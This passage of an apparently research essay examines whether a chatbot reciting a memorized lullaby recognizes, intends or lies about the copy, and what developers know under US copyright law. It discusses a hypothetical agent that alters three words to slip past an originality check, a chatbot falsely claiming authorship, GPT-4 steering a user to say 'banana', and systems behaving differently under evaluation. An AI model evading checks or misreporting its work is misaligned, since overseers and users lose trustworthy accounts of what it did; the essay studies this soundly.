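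A reliable switch would show that certain connections cause recitation, but not that the model registers anything. A familiarity signal has to carry the information that the model has seen the text before. The probe studies found such information, though it seems to have little effect, and the circuit study found parts with a large effect that nobody has shown to carry it. To establish use in Chalmers's sense, a researcher would have to find a part of the model that carries the information and also has a large effect.

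### A difference in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) come closer to connecting the two in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method starts from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. The curvature in a given direction describes how steeply the loss rises when we nudge the weights that way.

Suppose one direction in the weights helps with grammar and another helps only with a particular song. Changing the weights slightly along the grammar direction makes predictions worse for almost every text, while changing them along the other hurts predictions for one song and barely changes the average over millions of texts. Directions with low average curvature, where small changes to the weights have little effect on average error, should therefore be the ones that store individual passages.

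Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B. They sorted the directions in each weight matrix by curvature and measured how strongly text activated them. In the 22nd layer, memorized text activated the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature 23.1% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the 10% with the highest curvature 26% more strongly than memorized text did. When they removed low-curvature directions, the model recited much less memorized text, even from passages they had not targeted.

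Here the directions that respond to memorized text also help produce it, as they must if the model uses them. But they aren't specific to recitation. Removing them also damaged arithmetic and the model's ability to recall facts without a source text, though it left logical reasoning intact. A strong response could therefore mean that the model is reciting a song, adding two numbers or recalling the capital of France. If the response is a signal, it is closer to a signal that the task needs specific stored detail than a signal that someone else wrote the text.

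### What models can report

Models seem able to learn some facts about what they have memorized. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on the diaries of fictitious people, each diary with one to eight entries. They then asked for all of one person's entries in order. To answer correctly, a model had to reproduce every entry and stop at the right point. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries. With enough parameters and training examples, larger ones usually stopped in the right place.

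The models had trained on many examples of this exact task, and no one asked them whether a particular text was old or new. The result therefore shows that models can learn to act on how much they have stored about a person, but not that a chatbot will notice, without being asked, that it is reciting a stored verse.

Without such training, a model's answers can be far less informative than its activations. Ji and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama 2 would answer it faithfully or make something up. The probes were correct about 84% of the time across 15 kinds of task. When the researchers asked the model whether it could answer accurately, it tended to answer yes regardless, so the information the probes decoded evidently did not reach its answers. However, a probe trained on translation was correct only 37.5% of the time on question answering,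 a clear failure of uniformity.

Larger models' ratings of their own abilities are also unstable. *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) had four chatbots from 2024 and 2025 write science and engineering problems that the chatbots rated as solvable. The researchers then replaced some technical terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated 46% of the altered problems as beyond its abilities, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rated 79% that way.

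Kale and Nadadur think the chatbots mistook memorized solutions for an ability to reason. That is possible, but they didn't check whether the original problems were in the training data. They used another language model to make some of the alterations and inspected only a tenth of the results by hand, so some of the altered problems may simply have been confusing. The study is better evidence that such self-assessments are unreliable than that memorization is the cause.

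Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-report more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Since the concept appeared nowhere in the text, these answers must have depended on the model's internal state. They are evidence that the model can sometimes report a planted concept, but they don't show that it can report when it is reciting memorized text.

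In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also planted the pattern for that word in the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for it.

A check like this compares the words with what the model was prepared to write. A recited lullaby would presumably pass, because the model's own activations led to those words. The chatbot could then correctly report that it had produced the verse itself, but be wrong that the verse was new. Kern was in much the same position when he swore he had not knowingly borrowed his bass line.

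### When training shapes the answer

Developers train chatbots in how to talk about copyrighted text, which makes the chatbots' answers harder to interpret. A chatbot that has learned to deny storing lyrics will do so whether or not it has memorized the song, and if it has learned to warn users that its verses may resemble existing songs, it will say so even about original verses.

Experiments on removing memorized text show that a model's behavior can change a lot without a matching change in its internal state. Rupa and Andy applied several published methods to the small Pythia model, including one that trains it to refuse. After the refusal training, memorized text became less probable, but a probe reading the last layer was as accurate as before, at 0.929. A harsher method made the text far less probable and wrecked the model's general abilities, yet the probe's accuracy was still 0.929.

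That figure rests on very few texts. When the labels are shuffled randomly, the best score from any of five layers still reaches 0.929 about once in twenty tries. A more controlled experiment by Rupa and Andy gives stronger evidence. They took a small model that had memorized several inserted sentences and trained a copy of it to imitate a model that had never seen them. The copy stopped reciting almost completely, but a probe could still pick out the memorized sentences from the copy's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the model being imitated.

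The copy therefore behaved like a model that had never been trained on the sentences, although its activations still showed that it had. A court or user would not discover that training by questioning it. The reasoning that some chatbots write out before they answer is not a safe substitute for examining the activations because, as Chalmers notes, it often misstates why a model gave its answer.

### Naming the song

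Suppose the parent asks the chatbot where the verse came from. The model now has the sixty words in its input and can try to identify them as it would any other quotation. If it names the right song, the information about the source was available in its weights, but the answer doesn't show that this information affected the model's output when it wrote the verse.

A wrong or empty answer is also hard to interpret, because language models often store associations in only one direction. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model would advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". Lyrics pages usually print the title above the words, so training on them teaches a model to predict the words from the title, but perhaps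 not the title from the words. The chatbot might therefore fail to name the song from a verse even if it could recite all of it from the title.

The chatbot might also name the wrong song with complete confidence. After a question about the source, the most probable continuation will usually be some title, even when no single title is very likely. A researcher could test for this by also asking about newly written verses that aren't from any song. If the chatbot gives those a title just as readily, its correct answers are much weaker evidence that it recognized the song.

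### How close is this to cryptomnesia?

In cryptomnesia, a person remembers something, forgets its source and mistakes it for a new idea. The lullaby fits the first part of this description well, since the model's weights retained the words and the model reproduced them without the song's title.

It is less clear that the model lost the source. Chalmers distinguishes a belief that a person holds even while asleep from a thought that is active at a given moment. In a model, the belief would be in the weights and the thought in the activations. The link between the verse and its title may have been in the weights all along, without the parent's request activating it. This resembles the position of a songwriter who would recognize the older tune as soon as somebody mentioned it. If the model instead learned the words from a forum post that never gave the title, it never learned the source.

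The comparison is weakest on the belief that the idea is new. Kern apparently believed his bass line was his own, but the chatbot's statement that it wrote the verse just for the child is poor evidence that it judged the verse to be new. What researchers have found in models looks more like the memory of the patient H.M., who got better at a puzzle he could not remember doing. Earlier experience affects what the system does in ways an outsider can detect, but the system's own account leaves it out.

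Just as people copy less when they have to think about where their ideas came from, chatbots copied less when Aerni and colleagues told them not to reproduce existing text. The instruction might have made the models draw on a signal that the text was familiar, or it might just have pushed them toward less common wording. A researcher could distinguish these explanations using a pair of models like Huang and colleagues', only one of which was trained on a given song. If the instruction works through familiarity, it should steer the model trained on the song away from the lyrics much more than the other model, even where both would be equally likely to produce them without the instruction.

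## Is reproducing the text something the model aims at?

Even if the chatbot's activations marked the verse as familiar, and the model used this information as it wrote, reproducing the song might not have been its aim. A patient who has a tooth pulled knows it will hurt, but goes to the dentist to get rid of a toothache. Similarly, a model could register that it was reciting while aiming only to give the parent a suitable bedtime verse.

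### Direct and oblique intent

Lawyers say that people have direct intent when they aim at a result, and oblique intent when they foresee a side effect as practically certain and go ahead anyway. In the usual example, a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, he destroys the plane "purposely" and kills the passengers "knowingly". In England, a jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he realized this.

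*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses legal rules to define intent for a machine. An agent directly intends a result if it aims at the result, foresees that its action may cause it, can observe or infer it, and could have acted otherwise. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, so a model that reproduced a song once in a thousand attempts could have been aiming at it every time. Anyone who intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it. For example, an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt an official.

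Under Ashton's definition, an agent aims at a result if it had an alternative that it considered less likely to cause that result. This is too broad, because the dentist's patient could have stayed at home, so the pain of the extraction would count as directly intended, although Ashton treats it as obliquely intended. Similarly, nearly any other reply to the parent would have been less likely to contain the song. To find out whether an agent wanted a result or merely tolerated it, we need to know what it would have done if the result had not depended on its choice.

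### Fixing the outcome in advance

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build their definition on this question. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if

E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′), with O fixed as it would be under a]

Here u is how much the agent values what happens, E is the average over everything it thinks might happen, and the maximum is over a reference set of alternative actions a′. The inequality holds if some alternative would be at least as good as *a* once O is certain to turn out as it would under *a*. O must also be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if we fix only some of the outcomes in O, or none. In a second step, the agent intends whichever possible value of O it prefers.

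For example, a man can choose between two jobs that both pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. The money is worth 5 units to him, impressing her 3 and pleasing them 2, and working subtracts 1. The first job is worth 7, the second 6 and unemployment 0, so he takes the first. Compared with unemployment, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because he would stay at home only if he were sure of getting both anyway. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her. What he intends therefore depends on which alternatives we put in the reference set.

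Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find a problem in the second step. Suppose that a recommendation algorithm gains when a user keeps watching, and that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. A sleeping user is the best possible outcome for the algorithm. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it therefore intends the viewing that happens during sleep, which it can't influence, and not the viewing it causes by showing addictive videos. Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing outcomes only in particular circumstances:

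E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with outcomes Y fixed in circumstances W as under π]

U is the agent's total utility, π is its policy and π̂ is an alternative policy. Y and W must both be minimal. An agent can therefore intend an outcome only if it believes its decision affects that outcome. The definition also covers instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they lead to something else. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

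Nobody can simply look up what a language model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version. If Γ(M) is what a system does in situation M, the system intended Y if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed)

Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple". By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its behavior only to gain something. GPT-4 is at best close to being such an agent, so a change in its behavior is evidence of intent but doesn't prove it.

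### Three versions of the lullaby

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives different answers for three versions of the lullaby case. The values below are invented.

In the original version, the parent asks for a lullaby and the chatbot drifts into the song. Suppose a suitable verse is worth 10 to the model and writing any verse subtracts 1. The song's verse and a new verse are then both worth 9. The model had no reason to prefer the song even before we fix any outcome, so O is not minimal and the model did not intend to reproduce the song.

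The result changes if the only alternative is to write nothing, which is worth 0. If the parent were certain to receive the song's words anyway, the model could write nothing and still get 10, so reproducing them would count as intended. But this comparison explains only why the model wrote a verse at all, just as comparing a job with unemployment explains only why someone works. To find out why it wrote these words, we have to compare them with other lullabies.

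In the second version, the parent asks for the song's lyrics by title, and only those words are worth 10. Reciting them is worth 9, silence 0 and a new verse −1. If the parent were certain to get the lyrics anyway, silence would be worth 10 and the model would choose it over reciting, so the model does intend to reproduce the song. Comparing the recitation only with a new verse gives the same answer. The aim comes from the user's request, as it did in the banana game. A model that returned invented lyrics by mistake would have had the same aim.

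In the third version, an agent drafts the song's verse and submits it to a program that checks for originality. Its training rewards passing this check. The draft fails, so the agent changes three words and passes. Suppose passing earns 10 points, changing the words loses 1 and starting again loses 3. The altered song then scores 9, a new verse 7 and the unaltered draft 0. If a pass were certain, the unaltered draft would score 10, more than the altered song, so the agent intends to pass the check. If instead the parent were certain to receive the song's words, the best alternative would still score only 7, less than the altered song. The agent therefore doesn't directly intend to copy, and does so only because it takes less work than writing a new verse.

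This looks like the wrong way round. The definition finds an aim to copy when a parent asks for lyrics, but not when an agent disguises a copy. Oblique intent fills the gap. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. An agent obliquely intends a side effect X if, by its own estimate, one of two probabilities is above a threshold C:

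P(X | a) > C  or  P(X | a and the result the agent intends) > C

The second condition covers a bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers are certain to die if the plan works. Similarly, the agent has information from the failed check that its draft matches an existing text, and it has changed only three words in sixty, so the parent is practically certain to receive a copy if the plan works. The drifting chatbot has no such outside information, so it could have oblique intent only if a familiarity signal inside the model affected its estimate.

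Ashton also discusses an exception for people trying to prevent the harm in question. A father who throws his child from a burning building knows the child will be hurt, but he does not intend the injuries. An agent might have a similar excuse if it changed three words because it estimated this would make the verse new. It therefore matters whether the agent was trying to avoid copying or to avoid detection.

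### Behavior that would separate them

If these descriptions are right, the three systems should respond differently when a researcher changes the situation:

| Change | Drifts into the song | Recites on request | Evades the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software blocks one of the song's distinctive words | Writes some other suitable verse | Looks for another way to convey the word, or explains the gap | Carries on, since a changed word helps it pass |
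| The system learns that every verse will pass the check | No change | No change | Stops altering words |
| The parent already has the lyrics | Still writes a lullaby | Has no need to recite them | No change |

The second change would also show why an agent edits its drafts. If it were trying to avoid copying, it would keep revising even when every verse was sure to pass.

The third change is hard to make without also giving the model new information. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the behavioral test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the user named it, or it may have made the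 connection from the start and become more cautious when the user mentioned it.

Naming the song to the drifting chatbot would cause the same problem. If it then wrote different words, a researcher couldn't tell whether it had lacked the source before or had just become more careful. Blocking a word is a better test because it doesn't tell the chatbot anything about where the verse came from.

A single reply also proves little, because chatbots sample their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how often a model behaves in a certain way from 30 responses at a time. Thirty responses would usually miss a verse that turns up 1% of the time, so an experiment on the lullaby would need a much larger sample or a request that brings up the song more often. The study also trains models to predict whether a given change would alter their own behavior, but notes that one could simply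 make the change and see. That test would also be better evidence in court than the chatbot's prediction.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a similar analysis for use after an autonomous system has caused harm, with separate measures of the system's agency and intention. Separating them makes sense because a result the system had little control over is weak evidence of what it intended. Any such test could fail if the system behaves differently under evaluation, a risk that Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge for their own scale. This risk may be especially high for an agent that has learned to get past an originality check.

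### Is the training objective an intent to copy?

The calculation for the drifting chatbot depends on the assumption that the model aims to produce a suitable verse, whatever the exact words. A critic could object that training gave it a different aim. Each training step makes the exact next word of a text more probable, so if a system aims at what its training rewards, a language model aims to reproduce its training data.

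Ashton and Franklin (2022) defend the premise for a different kind of system in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. They discuss reinforcement learning agents that have no model of the world. These agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and they never plan. When training ends, they have a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation.

Ashton and Franklin compare this to habit. People can act intentionally out of habit without deliberating, and in their view the reward function supplies something like a desire. They also mention the philosopher R. A. Duff's test, under which an agent intends the effects without which its action would be a failure. In training, a poor prediction of the next word counts as a failure, so reproducing the lullaby's exact words might seem to be intended under this test.

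The comparison with habit has a weakness. Ashton and Franklin rely on an account in which a person who acts from habit must at some point have consciously formed a relevant intention. A model may have habits without ever having done this. Someone who defines mental states by their function could drop this requirement, but would then need other evidence of what the habit is for.

Predicting text also differs from trial and error because the model's prediction affects its score but not the text. The word after "There are few" in Jane Austen's sentence is "people", whatever probability the model gives it. Ward and colleagues define intent so that an agent can't intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can affect. So during this stage of training, a model could at most aim to give the right word a high probability, not to make the word appear. Developers later train chatbots on replies the models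 have written themselves, but they mainly reward helpful and harmless replies, not exact copies.

Even when training does reward an outcome, the trained system may pursue something else. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Agents trained with coins in many different places did learn to go for the coin. A training objective can therefore become the system's goal, but researchers have to test whether it has.

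In training, the exact next word is usually also a word that fits the context, so a model could score well by learning to write what fits rather than to reproduce the text. To test which it learned, researchers could give a model the opening of a memorized song and ask for a new ending. A model that follows the request is not aiming at the original. If it reproduces the original instead, it might be aiming at it, or the opening might just make the original words very probable. An aim would be a better explanation if the model returned to the original after many different interruptions, and by different routes.

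Ashton and Franklin conclude that we can call an agent without a model of the world intentional only if we consider it together with the environment that trained it. For the agent that evades the originality check, we would therefore look at which of its own verses earned rewards. If altered copies earned them, that is much better evidence that the agent aims to evade the check than next-word prediction is that a model aims to copy.

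### "I wrote this just for her"

The chatbot's claim about the verse could be deceptive even if the copying was accidental, because the claim is a separate act. Ashton lists four elements of deceit in English civil law. Someone must make a factual claim, know that it is false and intend another person to act on it, and that person must act on it to their detriment.

The false part of the statement is its suggestion that the verse is new. To know that the verse isn't new, the model would need source knowledge, or at least a familiarity signal that affects what it says. It wouldn't need to know the title, because a person can lie about having made up a tune without remembering whose it is. If the model has neither source knowledge nor such a signal, the claim is an error.

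The relevant moment is when the model claims that the verse is original. A model that didn't recognize the song while writing the verse might still recognize it in the finished text in time to withhold the claim. The agent that failed the originality check has a record of the match, so if it tells the parent that the verse is original, the claim is hard to excuse as an error.

Ashton reports the view that oblique intent is enough for deceit, so the model could deceive the parent without aiming to. This view would cover a speaker who knows that the listener will almost certainly act on a false statement. The parent has little reason to doubt the chatbot, so the case would depend mainly on whether the model knew that the parent would almost certainly act on its false statement. Jurors might not require that knowledge. Ashton and Franklin cite research by Markus Kneer in which ordinary people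 were comfortable describing algorithms as deceptive.

People can also wrongly conclude that something is new when the chatbot never said it was. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) describes how this happens in science. Chatbots usually avoid claiming a discovery but report that they searched and found no earlier source, and the user then announces the result as new. Mossel calls this kind of uncredited reuse "automated plagiarism" and attributes it to the way models generate text, not to any researcher's intent. He does not measure how often it happens. A parent could make the same mistake by asking whether the verse already exists, being told that a search found nothing, and posting it online as original. If the chatbot did search and found nothing, its answer was true. If it never searched, its answer was false, and anyone with the logs could confirm that without examining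 the model's activations.

Researchers could test a claim like "I wrote this" by adapting an experiment from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Planting a concept in Claude before an odd word made Claude more likely to accept the word as intended. Planting it after the word had no such effect, so Claude's answer depended partly on its state before the word, not only on the transcript.

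A researcher could likewise strengthen or suppress a familiarity signal as the model processes the verse, then ask the model whether the verse is new. If the answers changed, that would show they depend on the signal. If the model claimed authorship equally often in every condition, the claim would look like a stock phrase. But according to VentureBeat, Lindsey calls the underlying ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", so one negative result would not show that a model can never tell whether a verse is new.

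Another approach is to take two models like Huang and colleagues' pairs, only one of which has trained on the song, and put the same verse into both models' replies. If both claim equally often to have written it, the claim probably doesn't depend on familiarity. But if the model trained on the song identifies it when a user asks for the source, and claims authorship when a user wants something original, deception would be a serious possibility, especially if suppressing the familiarity signal changed how often the model made the claim.

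## What did the developer know?

Courts have long used employees, emails and test results to decide what a company knew, and the chatbot's developer has all three, whatever the chatbot's activations encoded about the lullaby's verse. Developers seldom defend the copies they make in training by claiming ignorance. In asking a New York court for judgment against a group of novelists, OpenAI (2026) argues that training some models on their books was fair use. For the purpose of that request, it does not dispute that it trained the models on the books.

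It is harder to say what a developer knows about its model's outputs. The developer may have general knowledge that the model will reproduce some protected texts, without specific knowledge that a particular song will be one of them.

### How a company comes to know something

A company has actual knowledge of a fact if a responsible employee is aware of it. If the songwriter sends the developer a screenshot of the chatbot's verse next to the original lyrics, and a company lawyer reads the message, the company knows about the song. If nobody reads the message, the company at least has notice, because it received the information. A training file that contains the lyrics is weaker evidence, because nobody sent it as a warning and it may be one page among billions.

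Courts can treat a company as knowing something it deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a Hong Kong company bought one of SEB's deep fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so merely ignoring a known risk is not enough.

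A developer would therefore not be willfully blind merely because it never tested its model for memorized lyrics. If a manager canceled a planned test so that no record of the results would exist, the second condition would be easy to meet. The first would still be hard to meet, because believing that the model can probably recite some songs is different from believing that it can probably recite the song in question. The developer might well believe that about a hit that appears on dozens of lyrics sites.

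Courts sometimes also combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it, and the appeals court upheld that instruction. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims by combining facts that various employees knew innocently.

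At an AI company, one engineer may know that models tend to reproduce texts repeated in their training data, another may have read a list of the most repeated pages, and a third may have seen the songwriter's complaint. Together they have specific knowledge that none of them has alone. But if no employee read the list, combining what employees know would not produce that knowledge. A court would have to count the contents of the company's computers as knowledge, and Gervais and Nay's comparison between software and employees might support doing so.

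### Which rules require knowledge of a particular work?

Knowledge was central to contributory liability until *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider. Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that all nine justices agreed on the result, and that the seven who joined the majority opinion seemingly abandoned the old test of knowledge plus material contribution.

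Faegre Drinker (2026) quotes the Court's definitions of the two ways to show the intent now required. A provider induces infringement if it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", and a service is tailored to infringement if it has no "substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses". A general-purpose chatbot has plenty of lawful uses, so a plaintiff would need to show active encouragement.

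Justice Sotomayor would have kept the material contribution test and left room for kinds of secondary liability beyond these two routes, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony* (2026). Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* notes that the Court also declined to review a lower court's finding that Cox was not vicariously liable. Vicarious liability, which doesn't require knowledge, is therefore unchanged.

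*Cox* weakens one argument in the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI. In April 2025, Judge Stein found it plausible that ChatGPT's users had infringed, based on the publishers' many examples and their allegations of "widely publicized" infringement (quoted in IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, 2025). Such publicity is good evidence that a developer knows in general that users infringe, but after *Cox* that knowledge alone does not make the developer a contributory infringer.

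The other rules differ in what they require:

| Rule | What the developer must know or intend | Is general knowledge enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Nothing | No knowledge needed |
| Vicarious liability | Nothing | No knowledge needed |
| Contributory liability after *Cox* | It must intend people to use the service to infringe | No, and specific knowledge alone probably isn't either |
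| Willful infringement, for higher damages | It must know that it is infringing, or recklessly disregard the risk | Possibly, if ignoring the risk was reckless |
| Loss of the safe harbor for material that users store | It must know of specific infringing items and fail to remove them | No |
| Removal of copyright information | It must remove the information intentionally, with reason to know that this will aid or hide infringement | Not for the removal; open to argument for the consequences |

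*Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) distinguished general knowledge of infringement from specific knowledge. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. A federal appeals court held that these estimates alone did not show that YouTube knew of particular infringing clips, as the safe harbor rule requires, though willful blindness to particular clips could count. The safe harbor may not cover text that a company's own model generates. Still, if such a high estimate is not specific knowledge, neither is a developer's awareness that its model occasionally recites songs.

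### Removing the songwriter's name

Section 1202(b) of the Copyright Act protects information such as a work's title, its author and its copyright notice. Someone who removes this information is liable only if they do so intentionally and know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement.

The news publishers say that OpenAI violated this section when it prepared web pages for training. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) replies that its scripts searched thousands of lines of web code for blocks of natural language and kept those. An author's name elsewhere in the code could be lost as a side effect. OpenAI argues that knowing about a side effect is not the same as intending it. It points out that a 1995 bill would have banned "knowingly" removing the information, whereas the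 law Congress passed says "intentionally".

OpenAI thinks the first requirement calls for direct intent and that oblique intent is not enough. A recent appeals decision, *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), supports this reading. Shutterstock had stripped the embedded data from every uploaded image, mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information, and the court ruled in its favor. To win, the publishers would probably need evidence that a script was meant to find and delete bylines or notices. The jury had much more direct evidence against Course Hero, which removed a university's copyright information and added its own branding.

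On the second requirement, the publishers argue that a model trained on articles with their bylines would reproduce the bylines too, so removing them hides the source. OpenAI answers that no expert ran an experiment to test this. It adds that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged regurgitations that the two sides' experts first identified.

That answer works for users who paste in the opening of an article, but the parent typed nothing from the song and had no clue to its source. But the publishers' premise is uncertain. A model that learned the words with the title above them may still produce the words alone, since models often store such links in only one direction. Researchers could test this by training one model on pages with the copyright information and another on the same pages without it, then comparing how often each names the source.

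### What the training records could show

OpenAI's own account is strong evidence that it knew, in general terms, that a model might reproduce popular text such as a famous lyric. In its motion against the novelists, OpenAI calls duplication one of the most significant drivers of memorization and says it was removing duplicates by 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. For GPT-3 it also removed near-duplicates, and for later models it looked for phrases that many pages repeat, such as passages that book reviewers often quote. It says that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage.

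Removing duplicates is also evidence of care, but the same developer may make other decisions that have the opposite effect. It can delete repeated pages within a collection and then train on the whole collection several times because it considers the text especially good. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that the model was trained on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of a much larger web collection.

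Wei, Wang and colleagues show how an outsider might investigate such decisions in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025). They examined Pythia, a model whose training data is public. Its creators combined 22 datasets and repeated the ones they thought best, so the model saw some of them, including Wikipedia, up to three times. Wei and colleagues ask whether any such decision substantially affected what the model memorized, a question they borrow partly from the law on defective products.

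The ideal test would be to train a second model without the extra repetitions, but that is usually too expensive. Pythia's data, however, came with a random split between documents for training and documents for testing. The two groups differ only by chance, so Wei and colleagues can use the split to estimate the effect of the extra repetitions. They measure, among other things, how often the model correctly predicts the ten tokens that follow a forty-token prompt. No random split is available for studying the choice of datasets, so there they look for correlations between memorization and the overlap among datasets, which is weaker evidence.

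This method could show that a developer's choice caused memorization, but not that anyone expected it to. To show that, a plaintiff would need to know what the developer had read or measured when it made the choice. A developer that repeated a collection of lyrics in its training data after running tests that linked repetition to recitation would look much worse than one that did so before anyone had studied the problem. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements also count memorized facts and boilerplate along with protected expression.

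### Tests, complaints and filters

A developer that knows its model copies some text can use internal tests to list which passages it copies. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) show in *ParaPO* that this takes little work. They sampled a million web documents, gave a model the first 64 tokens of each and checked how closely it reproduced the next 32. They kept the 16,000 passages with the closest matches, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases.

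For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the share of book excerpts that it largely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, although the researchers had not trained it on those excerpts. Overlap with existing text in creative writing fell less, from 17.3% to 12.9%. The model's success rate at reciting public-domain texts on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%. When the researchers instead made the model unlearn particular books, it almost stopped reproducing them but copied about as much as before in creative writing. A developer that responds only to specific complaints may therefore stop its model from reproducing the songs it hears about without reducing copying in general.

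OpenAI says it used internal tests to build its output filter. Checking every output against trillions of words would have been impractical, so engineers identified the sequences its models were most likely to regurgitate and put those into the filter. It is a Bloom filter, which stores short numerical fingerprints of those sequences. It can show that a sequence is definitely not on the list or that it probably is. Changing a word changes the fingerprint, so an altered verse could get through.

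In a July 2026 motion asking the court to sanction OpenAI for withholding evidence, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe a larger effort, an internal program called Project Giraffe that they say began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. They allege that OpenAI searched its training data for *Times* articles, narrowed the results to those with a high "likelihood of regurgitation", and ran evaluations in May and June 2023, shortly after the *Times* complained about OpenAI's use of its content. If this is right, OpenAI had specific knowledge about at least some articles. These are one side's allegations, based largely on an OpenAI employee's testimony. OpenAI told the court that its analysis addressed a different question from the plaintiffs'.

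A filter is evidence of both knowledge and care, because a company cannot take care to avoid a risk it knows nothing about. For the lullaby, it is more informative to know whether the song was on the filter's list. If it was, and the filter missed it because two words had changed, the developer had specific knowledge and tried to act on it. If the tests never flagged the song, the developer had only general knowledge. The worst case for the developer would be if a test report included the song and the developer decided to leave it off the list.

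The date of the filter matters too. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was at fault, because that would discourage repairs. The publishers therefore probably couldn't use a filter that OpenAI installed after the *Times* sued to prove fault for earlier outputs, though they could use it to show that a filter had been feasible if OpenAI disputed that.

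A filter built from internal tests also makes willful blindness difficult to prove, because a developer that runs tests is trying to find out what its model does. Published research can put a company on notice even if it does no testing. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a January 2026 study in which Stanford researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book without bypassing any safeguards. After that, Google could not plausibly claim not to know that this model could reproduce this book.

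### Twenty-four in twenty million

OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news publishers all moved for summary judgment on September 4, 2026, asking Judge Stein to decide central issues without a trial. In its motion, OpenAI reports both how often the publishers' articles appeared in real conversations and how much of them experts could extract on purpose:

| Who looked, and where | Result, as OpenAI reports it |
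|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim instances, or 0.00012% |
| Publishers' experts, user conversations | From 0.000002% for *The Intercept* to 0.00011% for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group |
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | None in more than 68,000 outputs |
| OpenAI's expert, over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
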